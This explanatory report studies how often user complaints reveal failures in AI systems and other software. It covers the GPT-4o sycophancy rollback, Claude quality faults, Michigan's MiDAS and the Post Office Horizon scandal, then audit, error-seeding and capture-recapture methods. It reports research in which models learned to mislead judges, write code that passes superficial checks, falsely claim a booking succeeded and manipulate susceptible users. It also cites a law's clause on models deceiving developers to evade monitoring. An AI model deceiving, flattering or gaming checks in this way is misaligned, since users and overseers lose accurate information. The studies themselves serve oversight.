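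The numbers are small, but nursing homes also underreport an event that is hard to overlook. They failed to report 43% of the falls that put residents in hospital with major injuries, according to *Adverse Events*, HHS OIG's list of its studies. If organisations leave out that many serious falls, they will probably leave out a larger share of AI errors, which are harder to see and to attribute.

The problem is most severe under SB 53's deception clause. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the deception, so the duty does not cover deception it never discovers.

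## Case histories: when user reports revealed failures and when they did not

Investigations of individual failures contain details that databases lack, such as what users complained about, what the organisation's own tests showed at the time and how long correction took. In two of the four cases here, complaints about chatbots led to a fix within days or weeks. In the other two, an American state agency and Britain's Post Office accused people of fraud or theft because of faulty software, and correction took years.

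### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them when it should not have. People soon posted examples online, including one in which ChatGPT praised a user for stopping their medication. Willison (2025), who blogs about AI, called it a big story and had already heard from several journalists who wanted to cover it.

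Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests and gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests generally looked good. The users also seemed to like the new version, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the product.

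The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before its release. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly mentioned sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk before, but none of the tests they used to approve a release measured it. The figures were good, so OpenAI released the model despite a few testers' unease.

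OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and monitored early use over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it was watching but does not say how much the public complaints contributed.

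The number of users may help explain why the problem quickly became obvious after tests had missed it. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in a million of them had posted a startling answer, the public would have seen 500 examples. At that rate, a test with 100,000 users would probably have produced none.

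Sharing the answers probably helped too. Someone who reads that their business plan is brilliant may be pleased, but they have more reason to doubt the compliment after seeing ChatGPT say the same about a stranger's terrible plan. Ratings don't involve that comparison because each user rates only their own answers.

### Training on what users fail to notice

OpenAI had also used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on those ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

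The company first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, it published a second account describing a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment in which it removed only the ratings. The episode fits the theory that training on ratings makes models flatter users, but doesn't prove it.

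The theory itself is simple. A user can only penalise an error they notice, so training on ratings rewards a model for making fewer errors and also for making errors that are harder to notice. Suppose a model can answer in two styles:

| Per 100 answers | Plain style | Confident, flattering style |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 10 | 15 |
| Share of wrong answers that users notice | 60% | 20% |
| Wrong answers that users notice | 6 | 3 |

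If users give a thumbs-down to every error they notice and a thumbs-up to everything else, the flattering style gets better ratings despite producing 50% more errors, so training would push the model towards it. Complaints would then halve, because the detection rate would drop from 60% to 20%. This would happen even if users stayed just as attentive, because the errors themselves had changed.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. They applied it to models that answered questions about long passages and wrote computer programs, then asked people to judge the answers within a few minutes. After training, judges accepted more of the models' answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers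 that judges accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 points for the programs.

The judges' detection rate thus fell by the same amounts. Ordinary users would probably catch fewer mistakes than the judges, whose job was to look for them. Without being told to mislead anyone, the trained models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence for wrong answers and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests a judge was likely to run.

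In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots directly on the reactions of simulated users. In one setting, a chatbot learned to claim that it had made a booking when the booking had failed, because users who believed the claim gave it good ratings. In another experiment, where only 2% of the simulated users responded well to manipulation, the chatbot learned to recognise those users and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. A developer who spot-checked ordinary conversations could easily miss that behaviour.

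The two studies show that training on approval can produce errors that the people giving approval don't notice. We can't infer from them how often today's products mislead people, because both used models that are now old, and the users in Williams and colleagues' study were language models.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence about how real people rate flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, they found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. They then ran experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also rated these answers higher in quality and trusted the chatbot more.

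Because the researchers assigned the answers at random, this is strong evidence that flattery itself raises ratings. It also reveals a problem that more careful reading would not solve. Unlike a doctor who notices a wrong dose, someone who enjoys taking bad advice has no complaint to make.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's AI model Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse, and they were right. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the infrastructure that runs the models:

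- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally caused Claude to put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or to make syntax errors in code.
- Also on 25 August, a software change triggered a hidden fault in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. As a result, Claude sometimes failed to consider the most likely next word.

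The first fault initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across its servers, which accidentally sent many more of them to the wrong servers. Negative reports jumped that day, but staff didn't immediately connect them with the change. Two days later, the share of affected requests peaked at 16%.

A calculation shows why complaints could reveal the larger problem but not the smaller one. Suppose users complain about 1% of normal answers and 10% of affected ones. Out of 100,000 answers, a developer would normally get 1,000 complaints. With 0.8% of answers affected, the number would rise to 1,072, which could easily be an ordinary fluctuation. With 16% affected, it would be 2,440. At 0.8%, users would be reporting the fault every day, but nobody could pick those complaints out from the rest.

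Anthropic's own tests also failed to detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still finish a test task correctly. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the problems went unnoticed internally for too long.

Even after staff took the complaints seriously, they had trouble finding the cause. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different kinds of hardware, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. After one request went to the wrong server, a user's follow-up messages usually went there too, so one person could get bad responses from Claude all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

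The compiler fault was even harder to diagnose. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. An engineer who tried to confirm a user's report might therefore get a good answer.

Privacy rules made the search slower. Anthropic limits its engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. Clicking the feedback button made it easier for engineers to examine the faulty conversation, while a complaint on social media without a copy of the exchange gave them much less to work with.

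Anthropic fixed the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after it began but only six days after complaints jumped. The fix did not reach every platform until 18 September. Anthropic removed the cause of the stray characters after eight days. The compiler fault lasted until 4 September for one model and 12 September for another. Anthropic also undid the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the fault there. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

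### Later complaints of decline

Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and planning to run them continuously on its live systems. About half a year later, users again noticed a decline before the company's tests did. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in the spring of 2026:

| Change | Effect | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | It seemed less intelligent to users | 4 March to 7 April |
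| A bug repeatedly deleted its earlier reasoning | It became forgetful and repeated itself | 26 March to 10 April |
| A new instruction told it to write shorter messages | The quality of its code fell | 16 to 20 April |

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Neither its employees' use of the product nor its tests initially reproduced the problems, partly because many employees weren't using the same version as the public. An unrelated internal experiment made the deletion bug harder to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed its reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions.

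The deletion bug had got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and employees' everyday use. It appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and engineers needed over a week to find and confirm the cause. Some customers had separately complained that they were reaching their usage limits too fast. Anthropic believes the same bug caused this, because deleting the reasoning also prevented the system from reusing work it had already done. The users who reported these two symptoms could not have known that they were related.

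The instruction to write shorter messages had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the harm only when it ran a broader set of tests during the investigation, and one of those tests showed a 3% drop. Few users could recognise a change that small from their own work.

Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the problems because people used the feedback command or posted specific examples that others could reproduce. General complaints gave the company a reason to look, but developers cannot do much with a message that Claude "feels dumber".

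In October 2025, OpenAI investigated its coding agent, Codex, after users reported that it was getting worse. The reports had some basis, but Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported that the team had found no single large fault that would explain a consistent decline. It found several smaller ones, along with changes in behaviour over time that new features had partly encouraged.

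In a more recent example, over 60% of more than 1,200 voters in a poll by the technology site Android Authority said that Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months (Walker, 2026, *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*). Like product ratings, the poll is open to selection bias, especially since the site had already published an article about complaints that Gemini was getting "dumber". Some voters may also have started to notice faults that had always been there. The poll is a good reason to test Gemini, but it can't show whether the model has changed.

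### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. It compared claimants' statements with employers' records to find discrepancies. For almost two years, it could also issue fraud findings without human review. The state then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take wages or tax refunds to collect the debt.

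MiDAS sometimes created the discrepancy by spreading a person's earnings evenly over a whole quarter. For example, someone might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lose their job and truthfully claim benefits for the other eight. Spread over the quarter, that comes to $500 a week, so the person seems to have been secretly working while claiming benefits.

The people accused could easily recognise this error because they knew whether they had lied, but few appealed. The allegations in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court case, help explain why. According to the claimants, the agency sent its questions to online accounts that many people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. Anyone who didn't reply within ten days could automatically receive a finding of fraud. Some people first heard of the accusation when the state took their tax refund,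 after the 30-day appeal period had passed.

An official who looked only at the number of appeals would have thought that most of the accused accepted the findings. The agency later reviewed old cases and found the opposite. Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, gives the results for October 2013 to August 2015:

| How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings |
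|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

About 44,000 of the 62,784 fraud findings, or 70%, were wrong. The error rate was lower, at 44%, when people were involved, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the comparison doesn't show that people corrected half of the machine's mistakes. An error rate of 44% is still far too high for accusations of fraud, and automation bias could be one reason for it.

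Judges overturned many of the findings that claimants did appeal, but only one case at a time. Lawyers who represented many claimants could see the pattern more easily. In April 2015, claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued the agency in federal court, and later that year the agency stopped relying on the computer alone to find fraud. It completed its review in 2017, nearly four years after the system launched. In 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle with people whose money it had wrongly taken.

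Users who notice an error cannot always report it. In the MiDAS case, many claimants noticed too late, and the agency treated their silence as a reason to rule against them.

### Horizon and the Post Office

Horizon is an accounting program that Britain's Post Office began introducing in its branches in 1999. It is not AI, but the case shows what can happen when users notice a system's errors and report them.

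Subpostmasters are self-employed people who run local Post Office branches. At the end of each accounting period, they compared the cash in their branch with the amount that should have been there according to Horizon, the Post Office's accounting program. When faults in the program created an apparent shortfall, they could hardly overlook it, because the Post Office expected them to make up the difference. Many called the Post Office's helpline.

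Alan Bates ran a branch in Wales. Between 2000 and 2003, he and his staff made 507 calls to the helpline, including 85 about Horizon and balancing the accounts. The Post Office ended his contract in 2003. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, called 91 times as his losses grew. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000 and won in 2007. He was left with legal costs of £321,000 and went bankrupt.

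The Post Office thus had plenty of reports, but it took them as evidence that subpostmasters had either made mistakes or stolen the money. Staff told many callers that nobody else was having such problems, and the callers had no way to check. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, but the Post Office and Fujitsu, the company that supplied Horizon, held most of that evidence.

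Each conviction then seemed to confirm that the program was reliable and the subpostmasters weren't, and it gave others a reason to keep quiet. Some covered the shortfalls with their own savings. Others signed accounts they knew to be wrong to keep their branches open, and the Post Office could then prosecute them for false accounting. In all, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon.

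The subpostmasters made progress once they found each other. In 2009, the magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven of them, and Bates helped found a campaign group the same year. In 2013, Second Sight, a forensic accounting firm hired by the Post Office, reported that the Post Office itself knew of two defects that had affected 76 branches. A group of 555 claimants eventually took the Post Office to the High Court.

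In *Bates v Post Office (No 6)* (2019), the judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Fujitsu's internal records had listed many of Horizon's errors for years. This evidence was decisive because it did not depend on anyone believing a subpostmaster. In 2024, almost 25 years after the first complaints, Parliament passed a law overturning most of the convictions.

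If a helpline records 85 calls as "user error", none of them adds to the count of software faults, even though Horizon might look like a success by capture rate.

### What made the difference

The four cases differ most in how long users had to wait for a correction:

| Case | Who noticed | What other evidence showed | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Some expert testers, then the public | Automated and A/B tests favoured the update | About five days |
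| Claude's faults in 2025 | Users | Internal tests missed the decline | Eight to 44 days, depending on the fault and platform |
| MiDAS | Accused claimants, judges and lawyers | A later review found 70% of findings wrong | Almost two years to end fully automated findings |
| Horizon | Subpostmasters | Fujitsu's own records listed faults | About 20 years to the decisive judgment |

Complaints worked best when a failure was sudden, affected many people at once and was easy to see. ChatGPT's users could compare the new version with the one they had used a few days earlier. If OpenAI had made the model slightly more flattering every month for two years, users might never have seen such a clear contrast. The routing fault in Claude was also hard to notice for its first 24 days because it affected so few requests.

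Visibility alone was not enough to get errors corrected quickly. A missing £1,000 is easier to see than a slightly worse answer from a chatbot, yet Horizon's users waited far longer for a correction than ChatGPT's. Horizon's users each saw only their own branch's losses and had no public place to compare them, while ChatGPT's users could post screenshots publicly. Michigan's claimants were similarly isolated until lawyers brought their cases together.

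The organisations also had different incentives to believe the reports. OpenAI and Anthropic could restore an earlier version with little loss and keep their customers happy. Michigan and the Post Office had taken money from the people who complained, so admitting the fault meant paying it back and accepting blame for the harm. Four cases are too few to tell how much of the delay came from this conflict of interest and how much from the kind of failure.

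These cases are also a poor guide to how often user reports succeed, because a failure that nobody notices is never written up. All four were published because someone recognised the problem and had enough evidence to convince others. Without the routine server change of 29 August, Claude's routing fault might have continued to affect 0.8% of requests for months, and Anthropic might have had no incident to report.

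## Trials and methods for keeping feedback informative

When Anthropic's routing fault affected only 0.8% of requests, the complaints it caused went unnoticed among all the others. To find such a fault early, someone has to examine outputs that nobody has complained about. Correcting ratings statistically, or having an AI model search logs for annoyed replies, makes better use of the feedback users give, but neither can reveal an error that users missed. Developers and hospitals can instead measure the capture rate directly and then try to raise it. Other fields have measured such rates for decades, but there is much less evidence on how to raise them.

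### Random audits

In a random audit, experts check a random sample of outputs, whether or not anyone complained about them. Suppose a hospital samples 1,000 notes drafted by an AI scribe, compares each with the recording of the consultation and finds errors in 40. Doctors had reported three of those 40, so the capture rate is 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%.

With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 20%. Narrowing it to between 5% and 10% would take about 430 errors, which means checking more than 10,000 notes.

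The hospital can get a better estimate from the same audit by using all of its reports, once someone has removed the mistaken and duplicate ones. Suppose the sample came from 50,000 notes, about which doctors sent 150 valid reports. If 4% of all notes contain an error, there are 2,000 errors, and the capture rate is 150 ÷ 2,000, again 7.5%. The uncertainty now comes mainly from the error rate, which is between 2.9% and 5.4% based on the audit, so the capture rate is between about 5.5% and 10.5%.

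Epidemiologists use the same design to count cases of disease. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) studied breast cancer patients in Atlanta, where hospitals report some of the cancers that return. Reviewers also checked the medical records of a random sample of 200 patients. Because the sample doesn't depend on who filed a report, the method works even when the reports are unrepresentative. The paper's formula counts every reported case once and scales up only the unreported cases in the sample. For the scribe, that gives 150 + 37 × 50 = 2,000 errors. The formula adds little precision here but helps more when people report a large share of cases.

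Auditors can also compare each draft with the note the doctor signed. Suppose 24 of the 40 errors are gone from the signed notes. The detection rate is then 60%, and the reporting rate is 3 ÷ 24, or 12.5%. This would show that doctors catch most errors but rarely report them. The 60% may be slightly too high, since a doctor who shortens a note can delete an error without noticing it.

An audit requires the hospital to keep recordings or transcripts long enough to check them. The calculation of the capture rate also assumes that auditors find every error in their sample. If they overlook the same subtle errors as the doctors, the true capture rate is lower than the calculated one.

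### Planted errors

A random audit finds few examples of rare errors, which may be the most dangerous. If one note in 2,000 contains a wrong dose, auditors who check 1,000 notes will probably find none. The hospital can learn how often doctors would catch such errors by planting some, a method known as error seeding.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes reliance drills for AI systems already in use. In a drill, an organisation secretly makes an AI system's advice worse and observes whether the user follows it. The mistake must be one the user would have avoided without the AI. Before the drill, the organisation chooses the mistake and assesses the risk. Afterwards, it checks for harm and helps those who missed the mistake, starting with a simple warning.

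Hunter and colleagues' main example is a program that drafts doctors' emails to patients. In about one email in 1,000, the program would insert a small but medically important mistake. If the doctor tried to send the email, the system would block it and explain that the mistake had been planted. Doctors could suspend these drills when an urgent message came in. For work such as nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

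Reliance drills remain a proposal. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial but report no results. In the trial, at least 150 medical students would answer questions alone, with AI help, or with AI help and one or two drills.

The best evidence on planted errors comes from airports. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener misses it, a message appears saying so, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*. Real bombs are so rare that, without these tests, an airport could learn little about how well its staff would spot one.

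Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. This is good evidence that planted images measure a real ability, but not that they improve it. Screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the planted ones, so the scores overstated how well they detected real items.

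Scoring one person reliably takes many planted images. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per screener were enough for a rough comparison, but that an average of 214 were needed to reach the minimum reliability they recommend when a score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. If one note in 1,000 contained a planted error, a doctor who writes 26 notes a day on 220 days a year would see about six planted errors a year and take more than 17 years to reach 100. A hospital could still combine the results of 200 such doctors, who together would see about 95 planted errors a month, enough to estimate their overall detection rate to within about ten percentage points.

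Combined results can also show when people are least attentive. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which screeners became worse at detecting planted images after ten minutes when their workload was high.

Planting errors more often would give precise results sooner, but it would also make doctors catch a larger share of errors than usual because of the prevalence effect. Airports plant images partly to get this effect, but it would distort a hospital's measurement of how carefully doctors normally read.

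Planted errors can also cause harm. If doctors miss half of 95 planted errors a month, the software has to intercept about 48 of them before anyone acts on the notes. If interception fails once in 100 times, a planted error will enter a patient's record about every two months. The software should therefore intercept each error when the doctor tries to sign the note, before anyone can copy it into a referral letter or medication list.

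Planted errors are hard to make realistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats the machine had added to loose items in a tray and 8% for those it had added to a bag. A wrong number planted in a note has no visual flaws, but it may still be easier or harder to spot than the scribe's own mistakes. Planting copies of errors that auditors have found in real drafts would help.

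Users may also learn to recognise the tests. Buser and colleagues found that detection of planted images rose over the four years at the airport they studied, but they could not tell whether screeners had improved or become familiar with the images. They also warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system indicates it contains no planted threat. Hunter and colleagues raise other concerns, including anxious staff, users who start rejecting good advice, and users who switch to AI tools their employer doesn't monitor.

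A small change to the method would help separate inattention from lack of skill. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, introduces one known error and compares results under neutral instructions and under instructions to look for errors. Suppose doctors catch 40% of planted errors in normal work and 90% when told to look for one. This would suggest that they can recognise the errors but have mostly stopped looking. If they catch 40% both times, reminders to be careful will do little, and they need better evidence or more training. The protocol's use in patient care is also only a proposal, and the paper recommends validating it with clinical cases first.

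### Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

A hospital may have a list of errors from reviewers who did not work from a random sample. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists developed to count wild animals, uses the overlap between two such lists to estimate how many errors are on neither list.

Suppose users report 80 errors, independent reviewers find 200, and ten errors are on both lists. Users reported ten of the reviewers' 200 errors, or 5%. If they reported the same share of all errors, then their 80 reports are 5% of the total, which must be 1,600:

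total errors = 80 × 200 ÷ 10 = 1,600

The two lists together contain 270 different errors, so about 1,330 remain unfound. The Chapman estimator, a standard correction for small overlaps, gives a total of (81 × 201 ÷ 11) − 1, or about 1,480 errors, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 720 to 2,240.

The calculation assumes that users are no more likely to report an error that reviewers find than one that they miss. In practice, an obvious error is easier for both groups to find. The following example has the same 80 reports, 200 findings and overlap of ten, but the true number of errors is 4,000:

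| | Obvious errors | Hidden errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Reported by users | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Found by reviewers | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| On both lists (expected) | 9.8 | 0.2 | 10 |

The estimate is too low because almost all the errors in the overlap are obvious. This low estimate makes users seem to report 5% of all errors, when they actually report 2%. Errors that neither group could recognise would not affect the estimate.

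The result shows no sign of this problem. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used a similar method to estimate how many of AI agents' actions were missing from incomplete logs. In one simulation, records of actions that one log could not capture were a fifth more likely to go missing from the other logs. The 95% confidence intervals then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but were barely wider than before.

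Poor matching makes the estimate too high instead. If staff fail to match two of the ten shared errors, the overlap falls to eight and the estimate rises to 2,000. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on computer-checked mathematics, notes that ecologists have the same difficulty when faulty genetic tests make one animal look like two. With careful matching, 1,600 is probably a minimum.

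A hospital that can draw a random sample should do that instead, since it already knows how many notes the scribe has written. Capture-recapture is then more useful for estimating how many errors the auditors miss. Suppose two auditors read the same notes separately, and one finds 30 errors and the other 32, with 24 in common. The estimated total is 30 × 32 ÷ 24 = 40. Together they found 38, so both missed at least about two.

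### Asking doctors to rate a sample

Asking users to rate particular outputs costs less than an expert audit. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which the hospital asked each of 31 volunteer physicians to assess ten AI-drafted notes on each of two days. Despite regular reminders, they assessed only 356 of the 620 requested, or 57%. That rate is still far higher than at the hospital system where physicians, without being asked, commented on less than 1% of consultations. Filling in the form took a median of 38 seconds, not counting the time to read the note.

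Physicians found that 18% of the notes left something out, 11.5% contained invented information and 9.3% wrongly included or misattributed something said during the visit. In 19 notes (5.3%), they found an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as a wrong dose or a false statement that the patient had diabetes. At the same rate, about 400 of the pilot's 7,545 notes would have contained such an error.

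Omissions were the most common problem, even though they leave no text to object to. The form may have helped physicians notice them by asking directly whether anything was missing.

The physicians were early adopters assessing their own notes, and they could mark only the errors they recognised. Asking for ratings raises the reporting rate but has little effect on the detection rate.

The hospital also obtained editing data from the scribe's maker for 960 notes. Physicians had left 143 of them (14.9%) unedited. The average share of words that a physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The researchers suggest tracking unedited and heavily edited notes over time to detect changes in vigilance, but they have not tested whether this works.

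A rise from 15% to 30% in the share of drafts left unedited would be a reason to investigate, because physicians who stop reading drafts also stop editing them. But the drafts could equally have improved. In the pilot, physicians had no concerns about 68% of the notes they assessed, so even physicians who caught every error might have left about two thirds of the drafts unedited. A steady share can also be misleading if physicians keep editing the wording but stop checking the doses.

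The share of drafts that physicians leave unedited is more informative when combined with an audit. Suppose auditors find 40 faulty drafts in spring and another 40 in autumn, and physicians left 6 of the spring drafts and 14 of the autumn drafts unedited. All 80 drafts needed a correction, so a drop in the number of errors can't explain the increase. The errors may have become harder to spot, which the hospital could check by planting equally difficult errors in both seasons.

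### Making errors easier to report

Sharma and colleagues built an interface to reduce the four barriers to feedback they had found in interviews. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, compare two answers side by side, or have the chatbot ask questions that helped them express a vague complaint. Twenty people completed one writing task with ChatGPT and another with the new interface, in random order.

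| Users' feedback | ChatGPT | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Said specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Was clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Average length | 242 characters | 585 characters |

Every difference except the one in clarity was statistically significant. The effects are large given that the underlying AI model stayed the same, although some of the extra length may be text that the interface attached from highlighted passages. Better feedback also took more effort. Nine participants felt that they still carried the burden of giving the right feedback, and participants overall did not rate their productivity or the finished text significantly higher.

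The experiment showed that an interface can improve the content of feedback. It did not measure whether people noticed more errors or would report them to a developer. The tasks, such as writing a fellowship application, had few right or wrong answers, so there were few clear errors to notice.

A proposed one-click report would apply the same idea to error reporting. The doctor would highlight the wrong dose and press a button, and the software would attach the draft, the matching part of the transcript and its own version number. Anthropic's engineers found specific, reproducible examples the most useful, and these reports would provide them automatically. They would also save time, since at ten seconds each, a GP could report eight faulty notes in 80 seconds. The hospital would have to protect the patient information in each report.

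The software could also ask for a report whenever a doctor changes a drug, dose or diagnosis in a draft. It would ask only whether the draft was wrong, yes or no. This might capture errors that doctors fix without thinking of them as incidents. The number of reports would probably jump as soon as the question was introduced, so the hospital would need a new baseline.

People might keep reporting errors if they are told what was done about their reports. Sharma and colleagues propose showing users how a developer has used their feedback, but they did not test this. The evidence is indirect. For example, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) cites research on social groups in which people contributed more when they learned how others used their contributions. It also cites findings that people become frustrated when they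 can't see what their feedback has changed. A hospital could test this by telling a random half of reporters what it did about their reports, then counting how many in each half report again.

Prompts that tell users to check carefully look less promising. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes contained defects that caused no visible failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it. A general reminder might only lead users to run more generic checks.

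More specific help can also fall short. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. This is worrying because users who feel more confident without being more accurate have less reason to check again.

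For a scribe, a better prompt might show the dose in the draft next to the relevant words in the transcript, so the doctor doesn't have to look for the evidence. The hospital should test this prompt with planted errors before relying on it. It should also limit the prompt to high-risk details such as doses and allergies, because doctors will soon click past one that appears on every note.

### How giving feedback affects trust

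Asking people for more feedback could change how much they trust a system, and so how closely they check it. Honeycutt and colleagues tested this in three experiments, using systems whose accuracy stayed at 80%.

In the first, 107 people reviewed a program that looked for human faces in photographs. Half only marked each result as right or wrong, while the others also corrected mistakes by drawing or deleting boxes around faces. Those who made corrections were more likely to think the program had got worse. The effect was small, explaining about 4% of the variation in their answers, and the two groups' trust did not differ significantly. The finding in the paper's abstract that giving feedback lowered trust comes from the team's earlier study. Telling people the program was learning from their feedback made no significant difference.

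The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 participants, used a program that sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the program's choice of subject, and some also changed the list of words it treated as important. Participants' trust in the program and their estimates of its accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups.

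In all three experiments, people perceived a change that had not happened. Those who reviewed photographs thought the program had become less accurate from the first round to the last, while those who reviewed text thought it had become more accurate. So a hospital that asks doctors whether their scribe has improved this year should not treat the answers as a measurement.

The experiments give little evidence that a report button will destroy trust or cure overreliance. But participants had to give feedback on every item, sessions lasted about 11 to 24 minutes on average, and the programs never learned from the corrections. Doctors who choose to report an error and later see it fixed might react differently.

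### A monitoring plan for one hospital

Suppose a hospital's doctors use an AI scribe for 20,000 notes a month. The following plan combines the methods above. It is a proposal, and the figures are invented. Each month, the hospital would record:

- the number of notes and doctors, and the version of the software
- valid reports per 1,000 notes, sorted by type of error, and how many reporters received a reply
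- the results of a random audit of 300 notes, including errors in the draft, errors left in the signed note and errors that someone reported
- the share of about 33 planted errors that doctors caught
- the share of notes left unedited, both overall and among drafts in which auditors found an error

At 15 minutes a note, the audit would take 75 hours a month, or about half of a full-time job. The hospital would begin planting errors in practice notes and move to real ones only after showing that the software reliably intercepts them. A month's figures are too small to interpret alone, so staff would combine three months at a time. They might see this:

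| | First quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Valid reports | 180 | 75 |
| Serious errors in 900 audited drafts | 45 | 36 |
| Of these, corrected before signing | 27 (60%) | 14 (39%) |
| Planted errors caught, out of 100 | 62 | 41 |
| Estimated serious errors in all drafts | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| Estimated errors left in signed notes | 1,200 | about 1,470 |
| Capture rate | 6% | 3% |

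For simplicity, all of the reports in this example concern serious errors. Reports have fallen by 58%. The drafts may have improved a little, but doctors now catch a smaller share of the errors, and at least as many seem to reach patients' records as before. A manager who saw only the fall in reports would overestimate how much the scribe had improved.

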